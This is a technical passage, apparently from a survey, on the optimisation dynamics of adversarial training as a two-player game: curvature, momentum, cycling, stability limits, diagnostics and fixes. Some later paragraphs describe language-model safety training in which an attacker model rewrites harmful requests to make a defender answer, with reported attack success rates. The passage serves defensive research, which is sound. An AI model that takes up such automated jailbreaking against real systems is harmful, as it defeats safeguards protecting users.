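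The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear over the whole budget. But Liu and colleagues describe PGD's examples as much stronger than FGSM's, so the loss must be noticeably nonlinear within the budget.

Direct measurements of input curvature are scarce. *Enhancing generalization in high energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* (2024) reports some for classifiers of simulated particle collisions. Training on FGSM or PGD examples greatly lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input features. Two methods designed to flatten the loss in the weights succeeded but left input curvature high. Therefore, measuring weight curvature cannot replace measuring input curvature. The lower eigenvalue also doesn't support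 strong concavity, because it only indicates less upward curvature, while strong concavity requires every eigenvalue to be negative.

Subtracting (c/2)‖δ‖² from the attacker's objective can make it strongly concave. With two classes, the objective becomes strongly concave within a linear piece if c exceeds ‖g‖²/4, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. However, this penalty changes the attack, because it discourages large perturbations even when the budget allows them.

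### Smoothness

Suppose the loss itself is smooth. Its gradient in the weights changes by at most L₁ per unit of movement in the weights, and by at most L₂ per unit of change in the input. For an attack budget ε, Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the worst-case loss Φ satisfies

‖∇Φ(θ) − ∇Φ(θ')‖ ≤ L₁‖θ − θ'‖ + 2εL₂.

The last term stays in the bound no matter how close θ and θ' are, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the best perturbation from one side of the budget to the other. The one-feature game attains the bound. With ρ = 1, the slope of Φ jumps by 1 at w = 0, which equals 2εL₂ for ε = 0.5 and L₂ = 1.

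Their experiments agree with this. Near the end of training on CIFAR-10, the minibatch gradient norm was almost zero in ordinary training but stayed clearly above zero in adversarial training, and it was larger for larger perturbation budgets. They also moved the weights a short way in opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two resulting networks. The perturbations were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but much less alike when they moved along the top eigenvector. The attacker therefore seems to respond to the defender mostly along the steepest directions, which will matter for the size of the coupling.

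The jumps grow with ε, so one remedy is to start with a small ε and raise it gradually. For the 18-layer network, this lowered the error under one strong attack from 57.3% to 55.7%. On handwritten digits, it also made training work over a wider range of learning rates.

Corners in Φ can keep the loss from falling steadily even when the attack is exact. Feng and Paudice construct a dataset for a linear classifier with a logistic loss, using one strong feature and a huge number of weak ones, each smaller than the attack budget. The weights on the weak features keep changing sign, as w does at the corner of the one-feature game. For every constant step size, the loss rises infinitely often, although it tends to zero. In ordinary training on separable data, by contrast, from some point on the loss only falls. The construction is extreme, though. With an attack budget of 1, a dataset that keeps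 the loss above a fixed level for 65 steps needs about 286 million features.

ReLU adds corners to the loss even without an attacker, because the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Liu and colleagues argue that their conclusion also holds for ReLU networks, where the bound on the gradient's change still grows with ε. Smooth activations such as GELU remove these corners but not the ones from the attacker's maximum.

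PGD and "free" training use sign steps, which are a more basic problem for the eigenvalue test. Because these steps use only the sign of each gradient component, the attacker's update no longer follows the pseudo-gradient F. It follows a function that is flat except where it jumps, so that function's derivatives contain no information about the coupling.

The one-feature game without a ridge penalty shows the effect. With gradient steps, every cycle takes 2π units of time. If the attacker uses sign steps instead, δ moves at a constant speed v, and a cycle that takes δ a distance r to either side of −0.2 lasts 4r/v. Smaller cycles are therefore faster, and close enough to the equilibrium any fixed step size is too large to follow the rotation. A ridge penalty shrinks the larger cycles, but w and δ still cannot settle, because δ keeps moving by a full step unless w is exactly zero.

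### When the perturbation is at the edge of its budget

An attack budget changes how w and δ move as well as limiting how far δ can go. In the one-feature game with ρ = 0.2, if w is positive, the attacker lowers δ until it reaches −0.5, where the projection cancels any further decrease. While δ stays at −0.5, the defender faces a fixed loss function, and w moves straight towards its best reply, −1.5. The pair does not rotate during this time because only w is moving.

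This ends when w passes zero, because the attacker's slope then changes sign and δ leaves the edge. The rotation resumes, possibly until δ reaches the opposite edge. This is how the budget turned the outward spiral at η = 0.3 into a cycle. With a fresh attack, δ jumps directly from one edge to the other.

Much larger step sizes work if the attacker's gradient still points outward at the equilibrium. Suppose the feature's mean is 0.8 instead of 0.2, which makes the feature robust because the budget of 0.5 cannot cancel it. The equilibrium is then w = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1.5, with δ = −0.5. For small disturbances, w stays positive and δ stays at −0.5, so the run is a heavy-ball minimisation in w alone. With β = 0.9 it converges locally for any step size below 2(1 + β)/ρ = 19, compared with a limit of 0.0011 for the non-robust feature, whose equilibrium was inside the budget.

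Pixels whose perturbations are held firmly at a bound at the equilibrium therefore do not affect the local stability analysis. Rotation can occur only if some perturbations are free to move in both directions. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, these are the perturbations to the non-robust features.

When the projection holds δ at the edge of its allowed range, the effect of momentum depends on how the program stores it. The heavy-ball formula uses the last actual move, δ(t) − δ(t−1), which is zero while δ is held there. A separate velocity, as in PyTorch, keeps building up. With β = 0.9, it approaches ten times the gradient. If the gradient then reverses at the same strength, the velocity takes seven steps to change sign, and δ stays at the edge until then. Setting the velocity to zero for every pixel that the projection has cut back avoids this delay.

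Beyond this local argument, little theory covers momentum under constraints. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) cites convergence proofs for the optimistic method in constrained zero-sum games but none for negative momentum. Shugart and colleagues' guarantee for alternating updates also assumes that both players are unconstrained. For a persistent attacker with a budget, the step sizes from the earlier sections are therefore starting points for tuning.

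### Illustration: weight decay as the only curvature

Suppose that weight decay supplies all the curvature in the one-feature game, with ρ = 0.0005, the value Xu and Zhang used. The equilibrium lies inside the budget, and the players update simultaneously. The eigenvalues are very nearly 0.00025 ± i, and the stability formula gives a largest step of 0.0005 at β = 0 and 0.0000026 at β = 0.9.

Xu and Zhang's runs all used β = 0.9, with learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, which are about 38,000, 3,800 and 380 times the second limit. At η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium would grow by about 20% per step until it was limited by the budget. At η = 0.001, it would grow tenfold in about 2,400 steps, or six epochs. Staying below the limit would not help in practice, because even at the best step size for β = 0.9, cutting the error tenfold would take about 1.4 billion steps.

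Those runs did not diverge, and the limit does not apply to them because they computed a new attack for every minibatch. The comparison is relevant to someone who keeps the usual learning rate and momentum but makes the attacker persistent.

Even for a persistent attacker, this is only an illustration, because it assumes a coupling of 1, which comes from the term −wδ in the loss. In a network, the coupling is a large matrix whose entries depend on the units. For example, measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 divides every entry by 255. The table shows how much the answer depends on the coupling, with ρ still at 0.0005.

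| Coupling | Largest η at β = 0 | Largest η at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000026 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00026 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.026 |

The limit on the learning rate is inversely proportional to the square of the coupling. With a coupling of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.01 would be stable even at β = 0.9.

The illustration also pairs the weakest curvature with the full coupling, which may be too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues' experiment with shifted weights suggests that the attacker responds most to movement along the steepest directions. If the curvature is 10 and the coupling is still 1, the eigenvalues are 9.9 and 0.1. Both are real, so there is no rotation, and the step-size limit at β = 0.9 is 0.38. Testing whether the conditions hold therefore requires measuring the curvature and the coupling along the same directions, because the eigenvalues of the weight Hessian give only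 the curvature.

### A guarantee for two wide networks

The strongest positive result for networks replaces convexity in the weights with convexity in the outputs. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, study games between two networks, F with weights θ and G with weights φ, whose loss has the form

L(θ, φ) = I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G).

Here I₁ and I₃ are smooth and strongly convex in the networks' outputs, and I₂ is bilinear in them. The loss is therefore strongly convex in F's outputs and strongly concave in G's, but it is neither strongly convex nor strongly concave in the weights. This property is called hidden convexity.

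It leads to the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. For the player that minimises, it reads

‖∇L(θ, φ)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(θ, φ) − min over θ' of L(θ', φ)),

where the gradient is taken in θ. The two-sided version adds the matching condition for the player that maximises. Unlike strong convexity, the PL condition allows many equally good minima, so it is compatible with swapped units and rescaled weights. It also rules out the false equilibria described earlier. Under the two-sided condition, every point where both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium.

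The step from hidden convexity to the PL condition uses the chain rule. The gradient in the weights is the gradient in the outputs multiplied by the transpose of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the outputs. If the smallest singular value of that matrix is σ, the gradient in the weights is at least σ times as large as the gradient in the outputs. Strong convexity in the outputs with constant μ therefore gives a PL condition in the weights with constant μσ². If σ is zero, no small change in the weights can produce certain changes in the outputs, and this argument no longer guarantees the PL condition.

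Most of the proof goes into keeping σ away from zero:

1. A wide two-layer network with suitable random initial weights has a large enough σ with high probability.
2. Because the network is smooth, σ stays large within some distance of the starting point.
3. While the PL condition holds, the steps of alternating gradient descent-ascent shrink geometrically, so their total length is finite.
4. If the networks are wide enough, this total is less than the distance in step 2, so the run never leaves the safe region.

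The run then converges to a Nash equilibrium exponentially fast. The number of steps to accuracy ε grows as (L/μ)³ log(1/ε), where L and μ are the smoothness and strong-convexity constants of the loss as a function of the outputs. It also depends on the width, the amount of data and the input dimension.

The required width is on the order of μ²n³/d, for n training examples with d input values each. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000 and d = 3,072) and μ = 1, this is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms. Comparable results for minimisation require a width of order n. The proof also makes the maximising player's step size 18κ² times the minimising player's, where κ is now the smoothness constant divided by the maximising player's PL constant. For κ = 10 the ratio is 1,800, which is close to letting the attacker finish optimising before each defender update.

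A separate theorem covers games in which each player chooses the input to its own network, whose weights are random and fixed. The loss again couples the outputs bilinearly and adds a small quadratic penalty for each player. With high probability, alternating descent-ascent reaches an approximate equilibrium in order (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis connect this to adversarial attacks, but actual attacks involve trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

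Both theorems apply to alternating updates without momentum, on networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, so neither covers the usual adversarial training set-up. The authors expect the analysis to extend to ReLU but leave that to future work.

The form of the loss is a deeper mismatch. The theorem for trained networks requires each network to process fixed data and a bilinear term to couple their outputs. In the standard per-example attack, the loss depends on F(x + δ), so the attack changes the defender's input. Replacing δ with the output of an attack network does not fix this, because that output still passes through the defender's network. A linear defender does give a bilinear term, wδ in the one-feature game, but there the attacker lacks the strongly concave term that the theorem also requires.

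### Minibatches as a changing game

All the results so far in this section assume a fixed loss. In training, each minibatch has a slightly different loss, so the players are in a slightly different game at every step. Feng, Fu and colleagues show that this can prevent negative momentum from converging at all, even when it converges in each of the games separately.

In their example, one player chooses a number x, and the other chooses y₁ and y₂. The payoff is x(y₁ − y₂) in odd rounds and −x(y₁ − y₂) in even rounds. The equilibria of both games are all the points with x = 0 and y₁ = y₂. If either game is repeated unchanged, alternating updates with negative momentum converge for suitable settings. When the rounds alternate between the two games, the iterates diverge exponentially for some starting points, whatever the step size and however negative the momentum.

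When both players use the same β, the proof simplifies. The factor λ by which an error grows over two rounds satisfies

(λ − 1)²(λ − β²)² = 4η⁴λ³.

At λ = 1 the left side is zero and the right side is positive. For very large λ the left side is larger, so the two sides must be equal at some λ above 1, and the method therefore diverges for every η. With η = 0.2 and β = −0.5, the distance grows by about 5% per round, whereas in either game alone it shrinks by about 1%. Alternating updates normally work because the second player's response pulls the pair back. Here the payoff has changed sign by the time the second player responds, so the response pushes the pair outward.

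For small steps, the growth over two rounds is about 2s²(1 − β)/(1 + β), where s = η/(1 − β) is the effective step. At the same effective step, β = −0.5 makes the divergence three times as fast as with no momentum, and β = 0.9 makes it one nineteenth as fast. The effect is the reverse in a fixed game dominated by rotation. Positive momentum averages gradients from successive rounds, and here those gradients largely cancel, while negative momentum amplifies the difference between them.

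Two minibatches from the same dataset will rarely have opposite payoffs, so the example proves that failure is possible but not that it is common. A more realistic model is a fixed game plus a disturbance that changes at each step. For bilinear games, Feng, Fu and colleagues prove that negative momentum converges if the sizes of the disturbances have a finite sum. Ordinary minibatches do not meet this condition, because the differences between them do not shrink as training proceeds. A minibatch's sampling error shrinks only as 1 divided by the square root of its size, so meeting the condition would require minibatch size to grow faster than the square of the step number, reaching roughly a million examples by step 1,000.

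The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes a second gradient at the new point, and uses that gradient to move from the old point. Both gradients come from the same game. Feng, Fu and colleagues prove that in periodic bilinear games with a common equilibrium, this method converges exponentially for small enough steps, whereas the optimistic method can diverge, as negative momentum does. This fits the earlier finding that, with noisy gradients, a method needs two gradients per minibatch to beat plain descent-ascent.

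Minibatches usually do not share an equilibrium either. In the one-feature game, a minibatch in which the feature's mean is 0.25 has its equilibrium at δ = −0.25 instead of −0.2. Because the equilibrium changes from one minibatch to the next, no method with a constant step size can settle exactly.

For runs with a fresh attack, Xu and Zhang calculate how widely the weights scatter. Along a direction with curvature h, where the minibatch gradient has noise variance γ, the variance of the weights settles at

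[η/(1 − β)] · γ / [h(2 − ηh/(1 + β))].

When ηh is small, the variance is about sγ/(2h), so it depends on momentum only through the effective step γ. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 at a fixed learning rate therefore increases the variance tenfold. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten undoes that, although the weights take some time to settle into the narrower spread. The formula assumes that the noise and the Hessian have the same principal directions, which Xu and Zhang found to be roughly true for the largest eigenvalues. It also assumes that every h is positive. Along a direction with no curvature, any noise makes the weights drift further and further from where they started.

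## Detecting cycling in a run and correcting it

Cycling is hard to detect from the loss curve. On the circle of radius 0.2 in the one-feature game, the shared loss stays between −0.02 and 0.02, so its plot looks almost flat while the classifier's weight keeps changing sign. Better tests compare the players' strategies at different times in the run or examine the pseudo-gradient F directly.

### Scoring saved defenders against saved attackers

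One way to detect cycling is to save both players at regular intervals and score every saved defender against every saved attacker on the same test examples. The saved attacker is δ for a universal perturbation, or the network's weights for an attack network. Ten checkpoints of each player require 100 evaluations and no further training.

The next step is to test one old attacker against the later defenders. If the defender is improving, the attack's success rate falls and stays low. If the run is cycling, the success rate falls and recovers about once per turn of the cycle. For small steps, a turn takes about 2π/(sb) updates, where s = η/(1 − β) is the effective step size and b is the rotation speed. The test needs several checkpoints per turn, because defenders saved exactly one turn apart look the same.

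In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) define a similar statistic for language models that train against each other. They take the attacks that succeeded at one step, measure how much their success rate has changed by a later step, and conclude that the defender has forgotten if the average change is clearly positive. This criterion can miss a cycle because the statistic starts at zero, turns negative as the defender learns to block the attacks, and rises no higher than zero when the cycle is complete. Comparing an attack's current success rate with its lowest so far is a better way to detect cycling.

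### Estimating the eigenvalues

Cross-scoring can reveal a cycle, but it doesn't show how far η is from the stability limit. That takes the eigenvalues a ± ib of the game Jacobian J. A network's Jacobian is far too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector v takes only two evaluations of F:

Jv ≈ [F(z + hv) − F(z − hv)]/(2h), for a small h.

Arnoldi iteration uses such products to approximate the outermost eigenvalues of J. It starts with a random vector, multiplies by J repeatedly, keeps only the new direction each time, and collects the results in a small matrix whose eigenvalues are the approximations. All the products should use the same examples, and any pixel held at the edge of its budget should stay fixed.

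The outermost eigenvalues may not be the ones that limit the step size. Take the earlier example with a curvature of 10 and a rotating pair 0.1 ± 0.995i. Arnoldi iteration finds the 10 first, although at β = 0.9 it allows steps up to 0.38 and the pair only allows 0.0011. One way around this is to apply the iteration to the linearised heavy-ball update, which maps the last two points to the next two. Its eigenvalues are the factors q. At η = 0.002 the rotating pair has a factor of modulus 1.0015, while the sharp direction's factors have modulus 0.95, so the unstable pair is now outermost. (Flat directions give real factors close to 1, which one can ignore when looking for rotation.)

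### The angle towards a late checkpoint

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed a test that needs only gradients. Draw a straight line from an early checkpoint z₀ to a late one z₁. At points z along the line, and a little beyond z₁, compute the cosine of the angle between the line and −F, the direction in which plain descent-ascent would move:

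c(z) = −F(z)·(z₁ − z₀) / (‖F(z)‖ ‖z₁ − z₀‖).

If a game has only pull, the cosine is close to 1 before z₁ and flips to about −1 just after it. If it has only rotation, the cosine is close to zero along most of the line, with a bump near z₁. Most games with both pull and rotation show the flip and the bump.

The bump appears because z₁ is never exactly at the equilibrium. Suppose the line misses the equilibrium by a distance ε. In a purely rotating game, −F is perpendicular to the direction pointing to the equilibrium. Far from the equilibrium, −F is therefore nearly perpendicular to the line too, but at the line's closest point to the equilibrium, it lies along the line. At a distance x along the line from that point, the cosine of the angle between −F and the line has size ε/√(ε² + x²).

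This reading works only if F is small at z₁. In a cycling run, the last checkpoint lies somewhere on the cycle, so the average of the checkpoints over one full turn is a better endpoint. The eigenvalues are stronger evidence of rotation than a bump, because uneven curvature can also produce a bump without a second player. For example, in a valley with curvatures 1 and 25, the cosine along a line at 45 degrees to both axes can rise from 0.73 to 1 just before the end.

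### Halving the step size

The last test is to restart from a checkpoint with η halved for both players and β unchanged, and to run for at least twice as many steps. The table shows how unstable scores respond to this change under each of the common causes.

| Cause | Sign in the scores | After halving η |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with η above its limit | Old attacks regain their success once per turn | Turns take about twice as many steps. The cycle persists, or shrinks slowly if η is now below the limit |
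| Heavy-ball cycle of the defender alone | The loss repeats even with exact, fresh attacks | Similar size and period, or no cycle at all |
| Chatter at a corner or from sign steps | Rapid jumps back and forth | About half the size, with a similar period |
| Minibatch noise | No fixed period | The spread falls to about 71% |
| Robust overfitting | Robust accuracy falls on test data while it rises on training data | There is no oscillation to shrink, and the fall often begins after a cut in η |
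| Catastrophic overfitting | Strong attacks suddenly succeed while the training attack still fails | There is no oscillation to shrink |

Noise can also sustain rotation around a stable equilibrium that the iterates would otherwise spiral into. The iterates then oscillate irregularly, with roughly the same period as the spiral. Making the minibatches four times as large halves the amplitude of this oscillation but leaves a true cycle about the same size.

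Wong, Rice and Kolter described catastrophic overfitting in 2020, in which accuracy against PGD can drop to almost zero within an epoch when the training attack is a single FGSM step. Attacking the current defender with many steps of PGD reveals this failure without using old attackers.

### What researchers have measured

The clearest measurements of rotation in trained networks come from GANs. Berard and colleagues trained GANs with two common losses on a toy mixture, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They found a bump in the angle every time, and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts. One loss gave eigenvalues closer to the imaginary axis, which means less pull for the same rotation.

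This does not mean that the runs were cycling, since F was small at the endpoints and most of the endpoints were stable. However, the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, so the runs had not reached a Nash equilibrium, even though the images were good. Similar measurements seem to be missing for attack networks trained against image classifiers, where cycling is still mostly inferred from theory.

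There is more evidence from language models, where the attacker rewrites harmful requests to get the defender to answer them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model in both roles. Averaged over three runs, the defender starts poorly and then improves steadily as the attacker's success declines. But averaging can hide cycles if the runs are out of phase, and the curves only compare attackers and defenders from the same point in training.

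*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* trains separate models at the same time. Rewards were fairly stable in its main variants, which learn from a judge's choice between two responses. A variant that learned from numerical scores had erratic rewards and a less robust defender. This instability could include cycling, but reward curves alone are not enough to tell.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) freezes one model while the other trains for a block of steps. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025), each player takes 8 steps per iteration. In a bilinear game, k plain gradient steps of size η against a frozen opponent equal one step of size kη, so lengthening the blocks has the same effect as increasing the step size.

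Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. It succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 training steps but only 14.3% after 300, below the untrained attacker's 33.5%. Two checkpoints are too few to tell whether it would have recovered with more training.

Yu and colleagues tested their own system, DACE, directly for cycling. Each round updates the attacker once and then the defender once, and the defender trains on a mix of new attacks and old ones that had succeeded. When they scored saved attackers against saved defenders, attackers succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against defenders from the same round, and no attacker exceeded 1.88% against a later defender. Success fell steadily as defenders got newer and rose as attackers got newer, with no sign of oscillation. But the same-round rates match 5 to 11 successes in 320 prompts, so the test could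 easily miss a small cycle.

Without the replay of old attacks, the success rate of early attacks reached 3.4 times its level in the full system. The defender was therefore forgetting how to resist them, but this figure does not show whether the forgetting was periodic. *AgentSafeEvo (2026)* extends joint training to agents that use tools and sets the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's average reward.

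### Choosing a correction

One inequality covers most of the remedies. Heavy-ball gives a gradient from k steps ago the weight β^k, so the average age of the gradients in each move is β/(1 − β), which is 9 steps for β = 0.9. Let A₁ and A₂ be the average ages for the defender and the attacker, s₁ and s₂ their effective steps, and h₁ and h₂ their own curvatures. With coupling c, small steps and rotation much faster than the pull, the expansion used earlier for the bilinear game shows that simultaneous updates converge if

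c²(1 + A₁ + A₂) < h₁/s₂ + h₂/s₁.

With alternating updates, the 1 drops out. The table lists the corrections roughly in order of cost.

| Correction | Extra cost per update | Closest test in trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the attacker's momentum | None | GANs |
| Alternate the updates | Up to one more pass through the network | GANs |
| Use unequal step sizes | None, apart from tuning | Common in GANs |
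| Decay the step sizes | None | Routine with fresh attacks |
| Average the weights | One stored copy of each player | Language-model attacker and defender |
| Use optimistic updates | One stored gradient | GANs |
| Use extragradient | A second gradient for both players | GANs |

**Momentum.** Lowering the attacker's β from 0.9 to 0 cuts A₁ + A₂ from 18 to 9 without changing the defender's settings. If η stays the same, it also makes the attacker's effective step ten times smaller. Removing momentum does little harm when the attacker has little curvature, because there is no long valley to cross. If the run still cycles, the next setting to lower is the defender's momentum. Negative momentum in the attacker cannot offset a defender at β = 0.9, because A₂ is never below −0.5.

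Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients, updated as m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)F, and divides each coordinate of m by the square root of v, a running average of the squared gradients. While v changes slowly, this is heavy-ball with β = β₁ and a step size of (1 − β₁)η/√v in each coordinate. With the default β₁ = 0.9, the gradients in each update are therefore as old on average as in heavy-ball with β = 0.9, and the effective step is η/√v.

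Dividing by √v makes the effective step grow as the gradients shrink near an equilibrium. The step eventually passes the stability limit, so a rotating pair can end up on a cycle where inward and outward motion balance. In the one-feature game with η = 0.001, and with v averaged over whole turns, the radius of this cycle is roughly 0.13 for β₁ = 0.9 and 0.007 for β₁ = 0. Halving η halves the radius and leaves the period unchanged, so the cycle looks like chatter. Running the halving test with v frozen is therefore safer.

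Alternating the players' updates does little while both have β = 0.9, as the one-feature game showed, so it is worth the overhead mainly once the momentum is lower.

Zhang and Yu point out that in a bilinear game, multiplying one player's step size by a number and dividing the other's by the same number does not affect convergence. The ratio of the step sizes affects convergence only through the players' curvatures. If the attacker has no curvature, h₂ is zero and the defender's step size drops out of the inequality, so only slowing the attacker helps. This conflicts with the earlier advice to speed up the attacker to reach local minimax points. A slow attacker can also be weak, so the defender still needs testing with fresh attacks.

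Decaying the step size η helps if at least one player's loss is curved in a direction involved in the rotation. In a bilinear game with plain simultaneous updates, decay can stop the outward spiral, but it never brings the players back toward equilibrium. Decay can also hide a cycle. After a tenfold cut in η, each turn takes ten times as many steps, so the players may look settled when they are only moving slowly. Spacing checkpoints equally in the running total of η/(1 − β), rather than in the number of steps, accounts for this slowdown.

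Averaging the weights over a full turn of the cycle gives a point near its centre, as long as the loss is close to quadratic there. The average has to cover at least one turn. For a cycle of 300 steps, a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each step removes only about 7% of the oscillation, while one that keeps 99.9% removes about 95%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* includes a controlled test of weight averaging, in which averaged models generate the attacks and responses for training. Replacing the averaged models with the current ones raised attack success from 4.7% to 19.9% on one benchmark and from 8.5% to 49.5% on another. The paper suggests that averaging keeps the players from overfitting to recent changes. This would also damp cycling, but the test did not measure it. The replay in DACE works similarly, although it mixes attacks from different times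 instead of averaging weights.

**Optimistic updates.** The optimistic method gives the current gradient a weight of 2 and the previous one a weight of −1, so the average age is −1. With simultaneous updates in a bilinear game, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and each player needs an average age below −0.5. The optimistic method meets this condition, but heavy-ball never can. For f = xy and η = 0.1, plain simultaneous updates increase the distance to the equilibrium by 0.5% per step, while optimistic updates reduce it by 0.5%. Optax's *Optimistic Gradient Descent in a Bilinear Min-Max Problem* runs this example with ready-made functions, including an optimistic version of Adam.

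Extragradient's trial step has a similar effect, and the method is more robust to minibatch noise. Berard and colleagues used it on the toy mixture because plain gradient descent was unstable there. On the image datasets, adding the trial step to Adam gave slightly better scores, and Adam alone sometimes ended at unstable points.

With the best settings that Zhang and Yu found for bilinear games, extragradient converges faster than simultaneous optimistic updates, even counting both gradients it computes per step. If the strongest coupling is ten times the weakest, cutting the error tenfold takes about 230 gradient evaluations with extragradient and 1,400 with simultaneous optimistic updates. Extragradient is this fast only with a very long trial step and a very short real one, which would be risky outside a bilinear game.

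### Complex-valued momentum

Jonathan Lorraine and colleagues found another way to get a negative average age, which they describe in *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games (2021)*. They let β be a complex number and move the weights by the real part of the velocity:

v(t+1) = βv(t) + F(z(t)), then z(t+1) = z(t) − η Re v(t+1).

If β is complex, with size r and angle φ, a gradient from k steps ago has weight r^k cos(kφ). With r = 0.9 and φ = π/8, the update adds the latest four gradients, ignores the one before them, and subtracts the seven before that. The weighted average age of the gradients is about −4.6 steps, so simultaneous updates converge on bilinear games when η is small. Each step still needs only one gradient, but the velocity takes twice the memory because it is complex.

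The gain in stability comes partly from shorter steps, since under a steady gradient these weights add up to 1.15, compared with 10 for ordinary momentum of 0.9. Lorraine and colleagues also compared several methods on games with different mixtures of pull and rotation. They found that ordinary positive momentum was best when the pull exceeded the rotation for every eigenvalue, so there is no reason to replace it in such a game.

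Their largest experiment used BigGAN, a large image generator, on CIFAR-10. They changed only the discriminator's β₁ in a variant of Adam and ran each setting with ten random seeds. The table gives the range of the best inception scores (higher is better).

| Discriminator's β₁ | Lowest of ten runs | Highest of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the default) | 8.90 | 9.10 |
| Size 0.8, angle π/8 | 8.96 | 9.25 |
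| 0.8 | 3.12 | 9.05 |

The improvement over the default is small. The failures at an ordinary 0.8 could come from longer steps rather than from the lack of a complex angle, because the Adam variant in these runs omits the factor 1 − β₁. Without that factor, a setting of 0.8 makes the effective step five times as long as the default, while the complex setting makes it only 1.6 times as long. Lorraine and colleagues suggest π/8 as a first guess for the angle, but they did not test the method on a classifier under attack.

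### One diagnosis in numbers

This example uses the one-feature game with ρ = 0.2, simultaneous updates, exact gradients, and η = 0.002 and β = 0.9 for both players. The run starts at w = 0 and δ = 0, and the attacker keeps δ between −0.5 and 0.5.

Once the run has settled into its long-term pattern, w swings between about −0.3 and 0.4. This cycling is visible in the loss of an attack saved at δ = −0.5 and tested against later defenders, which oscillates between −0.09 and 0.15 with a period of about 335 steps. Against a defender at equilibrium, the loss would be zero.

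The eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.995i, so the largest stable step is 0.00106, and η = 0.002 is almost twice that. At this step size, the largest factor has modulus 1.0015 and a turn should take 325 steps. The observed turns are slightly longer because δ stays at the edge of its budget for about 50 steps each time.

Halving η to 0.001 puts it just below the limit. A turn now takes about 630 steps, and each turn shrinks the oscillation by only 3.6%. If the oscillation were chatter, halving η would have halved its size and left its period unchanged, so the cause is rotation. The table shows the effect of each change on its own.

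| Change | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|
| Halve η for both players | 40,000 |
| Set the attacker's β to 0 | 1,240 |
| Alternate the updates | Still cycles |
| Cut the attacker's η to 0.0002 | 1,390 |
| Cut the defender's η to 0.0002 | Still cycles |
| Optimistic updates with no momentum and η = 0.02 | 1,050 |
| Optimistic updates with no momentum and η = 0.4 | 14 |

Removing the attacker's momentum works here mainly because it slows the attacker. Then raising the attacker's η to 0.02 restores its old effective step and puts the pair exactly on the stability limit, where it spirals neither in nor out. If η stays at 0.002, the loss from the saved attack at δ = −0.5 stays within about 0.005 of zero after 2,500 steps.
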